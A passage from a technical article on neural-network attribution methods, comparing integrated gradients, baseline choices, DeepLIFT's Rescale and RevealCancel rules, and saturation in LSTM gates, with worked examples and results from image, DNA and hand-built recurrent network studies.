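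The capped ReLU shows how the approximation improves. Its true attribution is 1, and the slope at the kink counts as 0 here:

| Steps m | Points before the cap | Attribution of x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 149 | 0.993 |

With one step, the algorithm is gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Each step needs its own gradient, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation as a single gradient.

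Saturation makes evenly spaced steps inefficient. If a photograph's curve rises only up to α = 0.2, just 10 of 50 steps fall on the rise. The other 40 should contribute almost nothing, but their gradients can add noise. According to *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), a long saturated stretch can dominate the result. Checking the total can miss errors in individual pixels, because they can cancel out.

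Different paths can satisfy completeness and still give different attributions. In the capped sum, a path that raises i₁ from 0 to 1 and then does the same for i₂ gives 1 to i₁ and 0 to i₂, with the same total as before. The 2017 paper argues for the straight path on the basis of symmetry, which requires two inputs to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal values and equal baselines. The paper proves that the straight path is the only single path that always satisfies this requirement. Economists already used the formula, under the name Aumann–Shapley, to divide a project's cost among its participants.

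### How Sundararajan and colleagues evaluated it

In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient in two experiments on GoogLeNet. In one, they ranked the pixels by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, about 10% of the image, in batches of 100. Across 150 randomly chosen photographs, the network's score fell further on average when they used the ranking from integrated gradients.

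They note that blacking out scattered pixels often produces unnatural images, and that the score may fall just because the network has never seen anything like them. Blacking out pixels also favours their method, since black is its baseline. Similarly, the Distill article found that a blurred-image baseline did especially well when ablation meant blurring pixels.

The other experiment used boxes that people had drawn around the objects. On 82 of 100 photographs, integrated gradients placed a larger share of its total attribution inside the box than the gradient did. The average difference was 8.4 percentage points. The researchers chose photographs whose boxes covered less than two-thirds of the image, and in which blacking out the box substantially lowered the score. It is therefore reasonable to expect attribution inside the box, but this can still be wrong. In a photograph of a cabbage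 butterfly, for example, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which GoogLeNet may well have used.

The researchers also spent a lot of time judging the maps by eye and generally preferred their own. They called this "clearly a subjective process prone to interpretation and cherry-picking", but also considered it the final measure of a debugging tool's usefulness, since debugging involves a person. They compared integrated gradients only with the gradient, leaving out methods such as DeepLIFT and saying these are harder to implement.

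*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example of how judging attribution maps by eye can fail. In a set of handwritten digit images, the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct answer, and a network trained on these images relies heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't examine the network, produces a map of the digit's outline. To a human, this map looks far more sensible than the correct one, which highlights the corner.

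Integrating gradients also did better in later comparisons, though by varying margins. Dhamdhere and colleagues selected GoogLeNet filters by their importance to a class and trained small classifiers on them. With five filters, the classifiers reached 68.9% accuracy using the researchers' path-based measure of importance and 56.9% using gradient × activation. With twenty filters, the accuracies were 87.8% and 84.4%. Two of the researchers also worked on the original integrated gradients method.

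In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) compared attribution methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Integrated gradients placed 51.8% of its positive attribution inside the object's outline and the plain gradient 48.8%, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the photograph and needs no baseline, reached 56.7%. Integrated gradients clearly outperformed both when they removed and restored the pixels that each method had scored as supporting the class, scoring 0.076, against 0.020 for SmoothGrad and 0.004 for the plain gradient.

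By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues had largely given up on this kind of evidence. They wrote that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the network or side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms such as sensitivity. Axioms can be used to prove that a method avoids certain errors, but they can't establish that the dimmed images are the right ones to examine.

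### Very dark images as evidence about bright ones

Integrated gradients gets most of its information from the steep part of the brightness curve. For most of the thirty photographs, that part consists of images with less than a fifth of their normal brightness. Few training photographs look like these dimmed images, so it is fair to question whether a network's response to them explains its response to the original.

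In the 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues reply that the highlighted pixels look representative of the class and that ablating them lowers the score. They think GoogLeNet should cope with changes in brightness, because its training images presumably included some dark ones. That argument doesn't apply to molecules, since no molecule contains half a carbon atom. For molecules, they argue that the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers anyway, and that the scaled values stay between 0 and 1. They also speculate that raising the input from a suitable baseline switches on the network's ReLUs at various points, so the path passes through most of the events that contribute to the prediction.

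The argument about molecules shows only that the network can process such inputs, not that it processes them the way it processes real molecules. The researchers also criticize ablation tests for using unnatural images, and the Distill article notes that the same criticism applies to the interpolated images that integrated gradients depends on.

Murphy and Shrestha demonstrate the problem with a function of two inputs that has a single bump. They keep the input fixed at (1, 1) and move the bump in a circle around the baseline at the origin. The bump stays far from the input, but the attributions change substantially when it crosses the straight line between the baseline and the input. Murphy and Shrestha object that the part of the path near the baseline counts as much as the part near the input. In a saturated network, though, the gradient contributes little near the input, so giving that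 part of the path more weight would risk bringing back the saturation problem. Their method replaces each point on the path with an average over many randomly varied inputs, which reduces the effect of the bump without removing it.

Other proposals change the path. According to *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), dimming brings in broad shapes and fine detail at the same rate, so fine detail can cause erratic gradients from the start. The paper's path introduces the broad shapes first. Blur Integrated Gradients, which Sarpong and Commey describe in their survey, starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. Both methods still use images unlike the training data, though the differences are not the same as those of dimmed images.

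### The baseline as a choice

The baseline also has to represent an empty input, and people can disagree about what counts as empty. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions explain the whole score. They add that a low score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. Using that photograph as the baseline would bring traces of the microscope into the explanation, so the baseline should also contain no signal. A black image and an image of random noise both meet this requirement, though the researchers found that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

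With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its attribution is zero whatever its gradient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a killer whale whose black parts integrated gradients fails to highlight. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour. The article also gives the hypothetical example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is 0, blood sugar gets no attribution, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

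The article compares several alternatives on Inception V4:

| Baseline | Reason for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The valid image farthest from the original | Every pixel differs from its baseline value | It contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | It resembles missing information to a human | It favours fine detail over smooth areas |
| Random noise | It has no single colour | Some pixels match the original by chance, unless one averages over many samples |
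| Many training images, averaged | It makes no assumption that pixels are independent | It needs more samples to reach completeness |

In tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, the training-image and random-noise baselines did best when ablation removed the highest-ranked pixels. When it removed a box around the centre of the attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than a random map. The article does not name a best baseline, because each depends on a different assumption about what a missing feature is.

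A poor choice of baseline can bring back the zeros that integrated gradients was meant to prevent. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives an example with a ReLU whose input is x₁ + x₂ − 2. On the straight path from the baseline (−1, −1) to the input (0, 0), this value rises from −4 to −2, so the ReLU stays off and every attribution is zero. The output is 0 at both ends, so there is no change to explain, although the paper presents this as a failure of integrated gradients. From a baseline of (2, 2), where the output is 2, the same method gives each input −1, because lowering the two inputs to 0 turns the ReLU off.

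## DeepLIFT on handwritten digits and DNA sequences

Integrated gradients handles saturation by running the network on many inputs between the baseline and the actual input. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) in 2016 and extended it in 2017. It runs the network on only the baseline and the actual input, records how much each unit's value differs between the two runs, and passes those differences back through the network in place of derivatives.

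### Differences in place of derivatives

Suppose a unit has the value t on the actual input and t⁰ on the baseline, which the DeepLIFT papers call the reference. The difference is Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the units x₁, …, xₙ that feed into t, and the contributions C must add up to the whole difference:

C(x₁→t) + … + C(xₙ→t) = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. It is completeness, applied to every unit in the network as well as to the output.

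Dividing a contribution by the change in x gives a multiplier, m(x→t) = C(x→t)/Δx. A derivative is the same kind of ratio for a vanishingly small change, whereas a multiplier covers the entire distance from the baseline. Multipliers also have a chain rule. If x affects z through intermediate units y₁, y₂, …, then

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) × m(yⱼ→z).

The rule holds because each yⱼ contributes m(yⱼ→z) × Δyⱼ to z, and x accounts for m(x→yⱼ) × Δx of that Δyⱼ. It has the same form as the ordinary chain rule, so one backward pass gives the multipliers for all the inputs.

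Two rules supply the multipliers for single steps:

- **Linear rule.** For a weighted sum y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the multiplier of xᵢ is its weight wᵢ. The constant b is the same in both runs, so it drops out.
- **Rescale rule.** For a function of one input, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid, the multiplier is Δy/Δx. If Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative, which this ratio approaches.

In the capped sum, min(i₁ + i₂, 1) at (1, 1), where both gradients are zero, DeepLIFT goes through the same three steps as backpropagation:

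| Step | Value at baseline | Value at input | Difference | Derivative at input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −1 for each input | −1 for each input |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The product of the derivatives is 0, and the product of the multipliers is (−1) × ½ × (−1) = ½. Each input rose by 1, so each gets ½. The two columns differ only at the ReLU, which is off at the input but was on at the baseline. (The 2017 paper locates the zero in the derivative of y with respect to h, but that derivative is −1.)

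Integrated gradients gave the same scores, and Ancona and colleagues explain why the two methods are similar. They prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is ordinary backpropagation with each unit's slope replaced by its average slope between its baseline value and its actual value. Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the path, while DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope separately and then multiplies the averages. A product of averages need not equal the average of the products, so the two methods can disagree in deeper networks. In tests on several image and text classifiers, though, their results correlated very highly, and Ancona and colleagues consider DeepLIFT a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies units together.

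Passing scores backward in proportion to contributions does not by itself solve the saturation problem. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method than DeepLIFT, also redistributes the output layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues show that its basic form replaces each unit's slope with f(z)/z, the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the slope. Basic LRP on a ReLU network is therefore equivalent to gradient × input, and it assigns zero to both inputs of the capped sum. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP, like DeepLIFT, avoids this failure by using a baseline, but this isn't true of the basic version.

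### Thresholds

The 2017 paper also describes a fault of gradient × input that is unrelated to saturation: the score can jump when the input barely changes. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10), with a baseline of 0. At x = 9.99, the output and gradient × input are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is 0.01, but the gradient is now 1, so x gets a score of 10.01. The constant −10 accounts for the difference between that score and the output.

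Here the function is flat at first and steep at the end, so the slope at the input overstates the effect of x, whereas in a saturated function it understates the effect. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give x a score of 0.01, and the score grows smoothly as x passes the threshold. Because both methods correct both errors, an experiment in which they beat gradient × input does not show which error made gradient × input do worse.

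### Two inputs that are both necessary

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule can also miss inputs that affect the output. The network o = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂) computes min(i₁, i₂), so its output is high only when both inputs are, like a logical AND. At i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, the output is 1, and setting either input to its baseline of 0 lowers the output to 0.

| Method | Score for i₁ | Score for i₂ |
|---|---|---|
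| Gradient × input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | ½ | ½ |
| Removing one input | 1 | 1 |

With i₂ fixed at 1, the output is min(i₁, 1), and i₁ = 3 is well past the cap. Integrated gradients gave the right answer on the same plateau in the capped ReLU, but it fails here because both inputs rise together from the baseline. Along the path, i₁ is always three times i₂, so the output never depends on i₁. The Rescale rule fails for a similar reason. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 at the baseline to 2, so its multiplier is 1. As a result, i₁ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0.

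The RevealCancel rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues added in 2017, keeps the positive and negative contributions to a unit apart. In this example the ReLU, f, receives +3 from i₁ and −1 from i₂. The rule calculates what each part does to the ReLU's output when it arrives first and when it arrives second, and averages the two:

- Positive part: ½[f(3) − f(0)] + ½[f(2) − f(−1)] = ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5
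- Negative part: ½[f(−1) − f(0)] + ½[f(2) − f(3)] = 0 − ½ = −0.5

These add up to 2, the increase in the ReLU's output. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so i₁ gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ gets 0.5. For any two positive inputs, each gets half of the smaller one. The averages are Shapley values for two groups of contributions, so there are only two orders to average over, however many inputs the unit has.

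RevealCancel can also assign nonzero contributions to inputs when the unit's output hasn't changed from its baseline. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 2) and receives +3 from one input and −2 from another. The total of 1 is below the threshold, so the unit stays off, as it was at the baseline. The Rescale rule gives both inputs 0. RevealCancel gives them +½ and −½, because the +3 alone would have switched the unit on. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale when anything below the threshold is noise.

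### Turning an 8 into a 3

The first experiment in the 2017 DeepLIFT paper used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it reached 99.2% accuracy on test images. The baseline was a blank image.

The test was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. A good attribution method should find the strokes that an 8 has and a 3 lacks. For each pixel, the score for the target digit was subtracted from the score for the original digit. The pixels with the largest positive differences were then erased, up to 157 of them, or 20% of the image. The methods were judged by how far this shifted the log-odds from the original digit toward the target, using 1,000 test images of the original digit.

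DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative signals. Integrated gradients, with either 5 or 10 steps, did about as well as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues infer from this that saturation and thresholding are not common on MNIST.

This is a reasonable inference, because integrating the gradients should have improved the ranking if many decisive pixels had near-zero gradients. It also means that RevealCancel's advantage must come largely from something other than handling saturation and thresholds, which the Rescale rule already does. Contributions that cancel one another, as in the min function, are the obvious candidate.

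Ancona and colleagues found evidence both for and against saturation in other MNIST networks. In a network built from tanh units, which can saturate, gradient × input matched the effects of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did, which they take as a sign that the slope at the input was close to the average slope. But removing single pixels can't reveal redundancy, and they found signs of redundancy in a network with sigmoid units. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and single-pixel ablation did not. Altering pixels in the order ranked by ablation changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that no central pixel matters much alone, but several together do. This is only one image, so it doesn't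 overturn the conclusion that saturation is uncommon on MNIST, but it suggests that testing single pixels would undercount it.

### Finding motifs in DNA

DNA is a better setting for the problem because biologists often want to know which letters a network relied on. Regulatory proteins control genes by binding to motifs, which are short patterns of the letters A, C, G and T. A network that predicts regulatory activity from a sequence should have learned some of these motifs, and biologists can use attribution to find out which.

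The 2016 paper has a small test of this kind, in which a network had to distinguish sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one of them. In the sequence that Shrikumar and colleagues plot, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns and gradient × input misses GATA. DeepLIFT did not yet have the RevealCancel rule, so averaging the slopes was enough to recover GATA, as expected if a plateau or a threshold had hidden it. However, the hidden units were PReLUs, which learn a slope for negative inputs instead of fixing it at zero, so the example is not a clean case of a ReLU that is off.

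In a more thorough experiment in 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. The sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1, and neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained both motifs, the GATA1 motif, and the TAL1 motif. The baseline at each position was the average frequency of each of the four letters, and gradient × input used the same baseline.

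For the "both motifs" task, an attribution method should give positive scores to both motifs. The researchers looked at strong matches to the TAL1 motif in sequences that contained both, and counted a miss whenever a match's total score was zero or less.

| Method | Misses TAL1 in the "both motifs" task | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Occasionally | Scores jump at a certain match strength |
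| Integrated gradients | Occasionally | |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale throughout | Occasionally | |
| Guided backpropagation × input | Never | Scores jump; credits TAL1 in the GATA1 task |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel in the fully connected layer | Never | |

The paper's text calls the misses occasional but gives no percentages. Using RevealCancel in every layer produced noisier scores than using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the others. The researchers think the convolutional layers act as motif detectors, so a detector that stays off has probably received only noise.

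Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both correct for saturation, but they still missed TAL1. RevealCancel, which handles inputs that cancel, removed the misses in this table. The task is an AND, like the min function, so the interaction between the motifs is the most likely explanation for the shared misses. Saturation could explain, at most, any additional misses by gradient × input.

Gradient × input and guided backpropagation had a different fault. Their scores rose suddenly once a match reached a certain strength, then differed little between strong matches and stronger ones, so both methods could give a weak, accidental match a high score. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute this to the jump in slope at a ReLU's threshold.

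### More realistic sequences

A genome is much more complex than two random motifs in a random background, so Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) aimed for more realistic simulations in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*. They started from regions of human DNA that are active in five types of cell, located the motifs, shuffled everything else and put the motifs back in their original positions. They compared how well different methods ranked the letters inside motifs above the rest. For each cell type, they used the 10,000 sequences that one of their networks most confidently classified as active.

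DeepLIFT tended to do best, although two of the three researchers had also developed it. More surprisingly, integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input. Too few steps were not the cause, since Prakash and colleagues got nearly identical results with 10 and 20 steps. They suspect the problem is the path from the baseline to the sequence, which passes through inputs the network never saw in training. The network's input for each letter is a 1 in one of four slots and a 0 in the others, but a point halfway along the path might be half an A and half a G. When they plotted the logits along the path, the logits did not move smoothly from the baseline's value to the sequence's, and sometimes moved further away from the sequence's value.

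DeepLIFT avoids this problem when the baseline is a shuffled copy of the sequence, because it then runs the network only on complete sequences. Shuffled copies were also the best baselines in the study. Averaging over several of them worked better than using an all-zero baseline or one of average letter frequencies, though going beyond 20 copies helped little. The baseline mattered much more than the choice between RevealCancel and Rescale, which performed similarly. RevealCancel may have looked more useful in 2017 because one of the tasks was designed to be an AND.

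The second-best method was to mutate one letter at a time and measure the change in the logit. Prakash and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why it did worse than DeepLIFT. The first is that changing one letter may not disrupt a motif enough to affect the output, which would be the same weakness that single ablation has in the capped sum. They suggest mutating several neighbouring letters together to address this. The second is that some motifs may have had no effect in their context, and the mutations correctly reflected that. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts every letter in a motif as important whether or not the network used it.

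### The same function, different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT on principle. Like guided backpropagation, it violates implementation invariance. Their counterexample consists of two networks that compute the same function:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0, and otherwise the expressions inside the outer ReLU are the same. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with baselines of 0, both output 1. The Rescale rule gives the following scores:

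| | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT on network A | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT on network B | 2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients on either | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In network A, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½, which halves the scores of both x₁ and x₂. In network B, the outer ReLU's input starts at 0 and its multiplier is 1. The threshold is inside the first ReLU instead, so it reduces only x₁'s score, from 3 to 2.

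Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule, which they say fails for finite differences. But the two sides of the inequality they print are equal whenever the intermediate difference isn't zero, because that difference cancels. The problem arises only when credit must be divided among several inputs. With a single input, summation-to-delta fixes the score, so the capped ReLU gets a score of 1 however it is written.

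They argue that two training runs could reach different weights for the same function, and that an explanation should not depend on which run produced the network. Prakash and colleagues accept that this dependence is a key drawback. In the example, both sets of scores show the same input raising the output and the same input lowering it, so the practical harm comes when people compare the sizes of scores, particularly across retrained networks. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores, but it depends on a choice of path that the function doesn't determine either.

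In return, DeepLIFT is faster than integrated gradients because it takes only one backward pass per baseline. With 20 shuffled baselines per sequence, DeepLIFT makes 20 backward passes, while integrated gradients, at 20 steps per baseline, computes 400 gradients.

### Where the rules are in use

DeepLIFT is still most established in genomics. In July 2026, the documentation for tangermeme, a toolkit for analysing DNA models, included a page called *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*. It covers a method that averages DeepLIFT scores over several baseline sequences, and according to the page, the choice of those sequences is critical. *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, by Meng, Sun and colleagues, includes DeepLIFT in its comparison of methods for selecting informative biological measurements.

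Outside genomics, DeepLIFT is available in Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch. In June 2026, Captum's *DeepLift* page listed support for only the Rescale rule, with RevealCancel promised for a later release. The developers' own code, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, includes RevealCancel, but they tested it with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, which are years out of date. For networks that this code can't handle, Kundaje Lab recommends Captum and two other implementations, none of which has RevealCancel. Most people who run DeepLIFT today are therefore probably using Rescale, which gives the larger input of a min function a score of zero.

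## Recurrent networks with sigmoid and tanh gates

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed closely in their tests, except on a recurrent network that multiplies units together. In such networks, one of the two multiplied units is usually a gate, a sigmoid that passes or blocks the other unit's value. A gate does this most reliably where its slope is near zero, so recurrent networks saturate partly by design.

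### Stored values and the gates around them

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries stored values from each step to the next. In the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, each stored value c and its output h change as follows:

cₜ = f × cₜ₋₁ + i × g

hₜ = o × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new value g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the result is passed on. All three gates are sigmoid units, and g is a tanh unit. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) explains that the gates are thought of as on-off switches, and that their values vary smoothly only to keep the network differentiable.

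A forget gate has to be very close to 1 to keep a value for many steps. After 100 steps, a gate at 0.9 leaves 0.003% of the value, one at 0.99 leaves 37%, and one at 0.999 leaves 90%. The sigmoid's slope at those three settings falls from 0.09 to 0.01 to 0.001. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) argues for gates that saturate faster, because networks with such gates learn long time scales more efficiently.

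In the product i × g, the derivative with respect to g is i, so a gate saturated near 1 passes g's gradient back almost unchanged. The derivative with respect to z, the gate's input, is g × i × (1 − i), which is near 0 for the same gate. Suppose g = 0.5 and z = 10. Setting g to 0 lowers the product by 0.5, and gradient × input also gives g a score of 0.5. Setting z to 0 lowers the product by 0.25, but gradient × input gives z a score of only 0.0002. Gradient × input can therefore credit a word that supplied the stored content but give almost no credit to a word that only opened the gate.

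### "More than" on the Penn Treebank

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues looked for saturation in an LSTM trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They picked 20 random passages from the test data and had the network predict a word from the ten before it. An LSTM receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers multiplied all ten embeddings by α, as they had done with the brightness of photographs. In 19 passages, the predicted word's probability was near zero at α = 0, fluctuated at intermediate values of α and levelled off near α = 1. In the other passage, the probability was already above zero at α = 0. The predicted word was the stand-in for words outside the network's vocabulary, which is presumably a common guess even without context.

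One worked example is a sentence that begins "the shareholders claimed more than". The network gives "than" a probability of 0.5307.

| Word | Integrated gradients | "Gradients" |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |
| Total | 0.5322 | 0.0031 |

Integrated gradients attributes the prediction of "than" to "more", as an English speaker would expect, while the gradient gives "more" a tiny negative score. The researchers judged this result by its plausibility and did not test whether replacing "more" with another word would lower the probability of "than".

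The paper doesn't define the "gradients" row. A word has one partial derivative for each entry in its embedding, so some rule must have combined them into one signed number. The most likely rule is gradient × input, summed over the embedding, since Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper calls that product a reasonable starting point for attribution. If so, the row's total of 0.0031 is exactly the slope of the scaling curve at α = 1, which fits the flat curves. The −0.0009 for "more" could then be a sum of larger terms that cancel. That would make the example better evidence that the score is flat along the scaling path than that every derivative for "more" is small.

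The softmax can't have caused this flatness. The slope of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which at 0.5307 is 0.249, almost the maximum of 0.25. If 0.0031 is read as gradient × input, dividing it by 0.249 gives a slope of about 0.012 for the logit lead of "than" over the probability-weighted average of its competitors. The levelling-off therefore happened before the softmax, probably in the gates and the tanh on the stored state, because scaling up the embeddings tends to push their inputs away from zero. The researchers did not record the gate values, however.

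Their other example is a passage in which the company name "ual" occurs twice, and the network gives the second occurrence a probability of 0.0062. At that probability the softmax has a slope of about 0.006, so small gradients are unsurprising and only the ranking of the words is informative. Integrated gradients ranks the first "ual" well above every other word, while the gradient ranks it below "after" and "news".

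### LSTMs with known answers

Nobody knows for certain which inputs the Penn Treebank network used. Hao (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* by setting the weights of several small LSTMs by hand, so that the correct explanation is known in advance.

The simplest network decides whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s. It stores a single value as a counter, adding v for each *a* and subtracting v for each *b*, and its gates stay open at σ(50). A tanh unit with weight u produces v, so v = tanh(u). Raising u brings v closer to 1 and moves the tanh further along its flat part, so u controls how saturated the unit is.

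Hao varied the setting in a larger counter network, which checks whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, with or without other letters in between. Four counters record the letters seen so far. Three more record the letters that complete a pair, and their input gates open only if a suitable first letter has already appeared. In *accb*, the *a* opens a gate, which lets the *b* add v to a counter. Removing either letter lowers the "yes" score to zero, so both are necessary. The score is a logit, so no softmax is involved.

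Since Hao publishes the weights, anyone can calculate gradient × input exactly:

| u | Gate opened by *a* | "Yes" score | Gradient × input for *a* | Gradient × input for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.151 | 3.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.533 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.581 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.9999993 | 0.642 | 0.000008 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.761 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.0000015 |

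The *a* loses its credit before the *b* does. It acts only through the gate, so its attribution score drops sharply as soon as the gate is wide open. The *b* supplies content and keeps its score until the tanh that produces v saturates too. In Hao's heatmaps, credit likewise moves from *a* to *b* as u rises, and at u = 8 the gradient × input heatmap is all zeros. Keeping the gate unsaturated doesn't solve the problem. At u = 0.6 the gate is only 28% open, so the network's output falls below the threshold for "yes", which is the wrong answer for this string.

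Integrated gradients still gives nonzero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 look quite different, although v differs by less than 0.001 between those networks. Judging from the weights, the cause seems to be error in approximating the integral, though Hao takes the difference as a sign that implementation invariance does not hold up in practice. Exact integration gives *a* about 0.50 and *b* about 0.26 at all three settings. But the gate opens abruptly at α = 0.62/u, which for u = 64 is within the first 1% of the path. With 50 evenly spaced steps, *a* would get 0.69 at u = 8, 1.38 at u = 16 and 0 at u = 64. The attributions at u = 64 would add up to 0.19 instead of 0.762, so the usual check of the total would catch the error. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that uses networks with known answers for molecules, also traces some failures of integrated gradients to spikes in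 the gradient.

### The same answers by another mechanism

Hao built a second network for the pair-finding task that gives the same answers as the counters but works as a finite-state machine. It clears its stored values at every step, and its current state affects the next step only through the input gates. Those gates are so saturated that their slopes are below one millionth, so gradient × input gives a score only to the last letter.

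Hao compared the methods by repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left, then recording how much of the string had been removed, where less is better.

| Ranking | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Removing one letter at a time | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
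| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The counter network in this test had u = 0.7, where saturation is mild. On the finite-state network, integrated gradients is hardly better than chance, so integrating along a path does not guarantee a useful ranking when gates carry the information.

Another of the hand-built networks reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next. The plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients all produced blank heatmaps for it. By completeness, exact integrated gradients cannot all be zero when the score differs from its baseline value, so the integration steps must again have missed the places where the output changed. Layer-wise relevance propagation did find the matching bracket.

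### Blank heatmaps from nearly perfect gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back in proportion to each unit's contribution, can also miss letters that affect the result in the network that compares *a*s and *b*s. After a prefix with equal numbers of each, the counter returns to 0. A stored value of 0 contributes nothing to the next step, so the method passes nothing back to any letter in the prefix, although adding or removing one of those letters would change the final count.

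Hao suspected that the saturated gates were to blame, and replaced σ(50) with σ(m) for smaller values of m. Gates slightly below 1 leak a little at each step, which stops the counter from returning exactly to 0. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced prefix:

| m | Gate value | Accuracy | Strings with blank balanced prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
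| 6 | 0.998 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 100% | 99.8% |

The gates in this network are constants, so no relevance has to be assigned to letters for setting them. Gradient × input gives the expected heatmaps, so the usual loss of gradient isn't the problem. Relevance propagation fails because it depends on the size of the stored value. With nearly perfect gates, the *a*s and *b*s cancel almost exactly, which leaves that value close to zero.

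### Gates in trained networks

The hand-built networks prove that an LSTM can get every answer right while gradient × input assigns zero to the inputs that decided those answers. They don't show how often training produces such a network. Hao concedes that we usually don't know what kind of computation a trained network has learned, so we don't know whether a given attribution method suits it.

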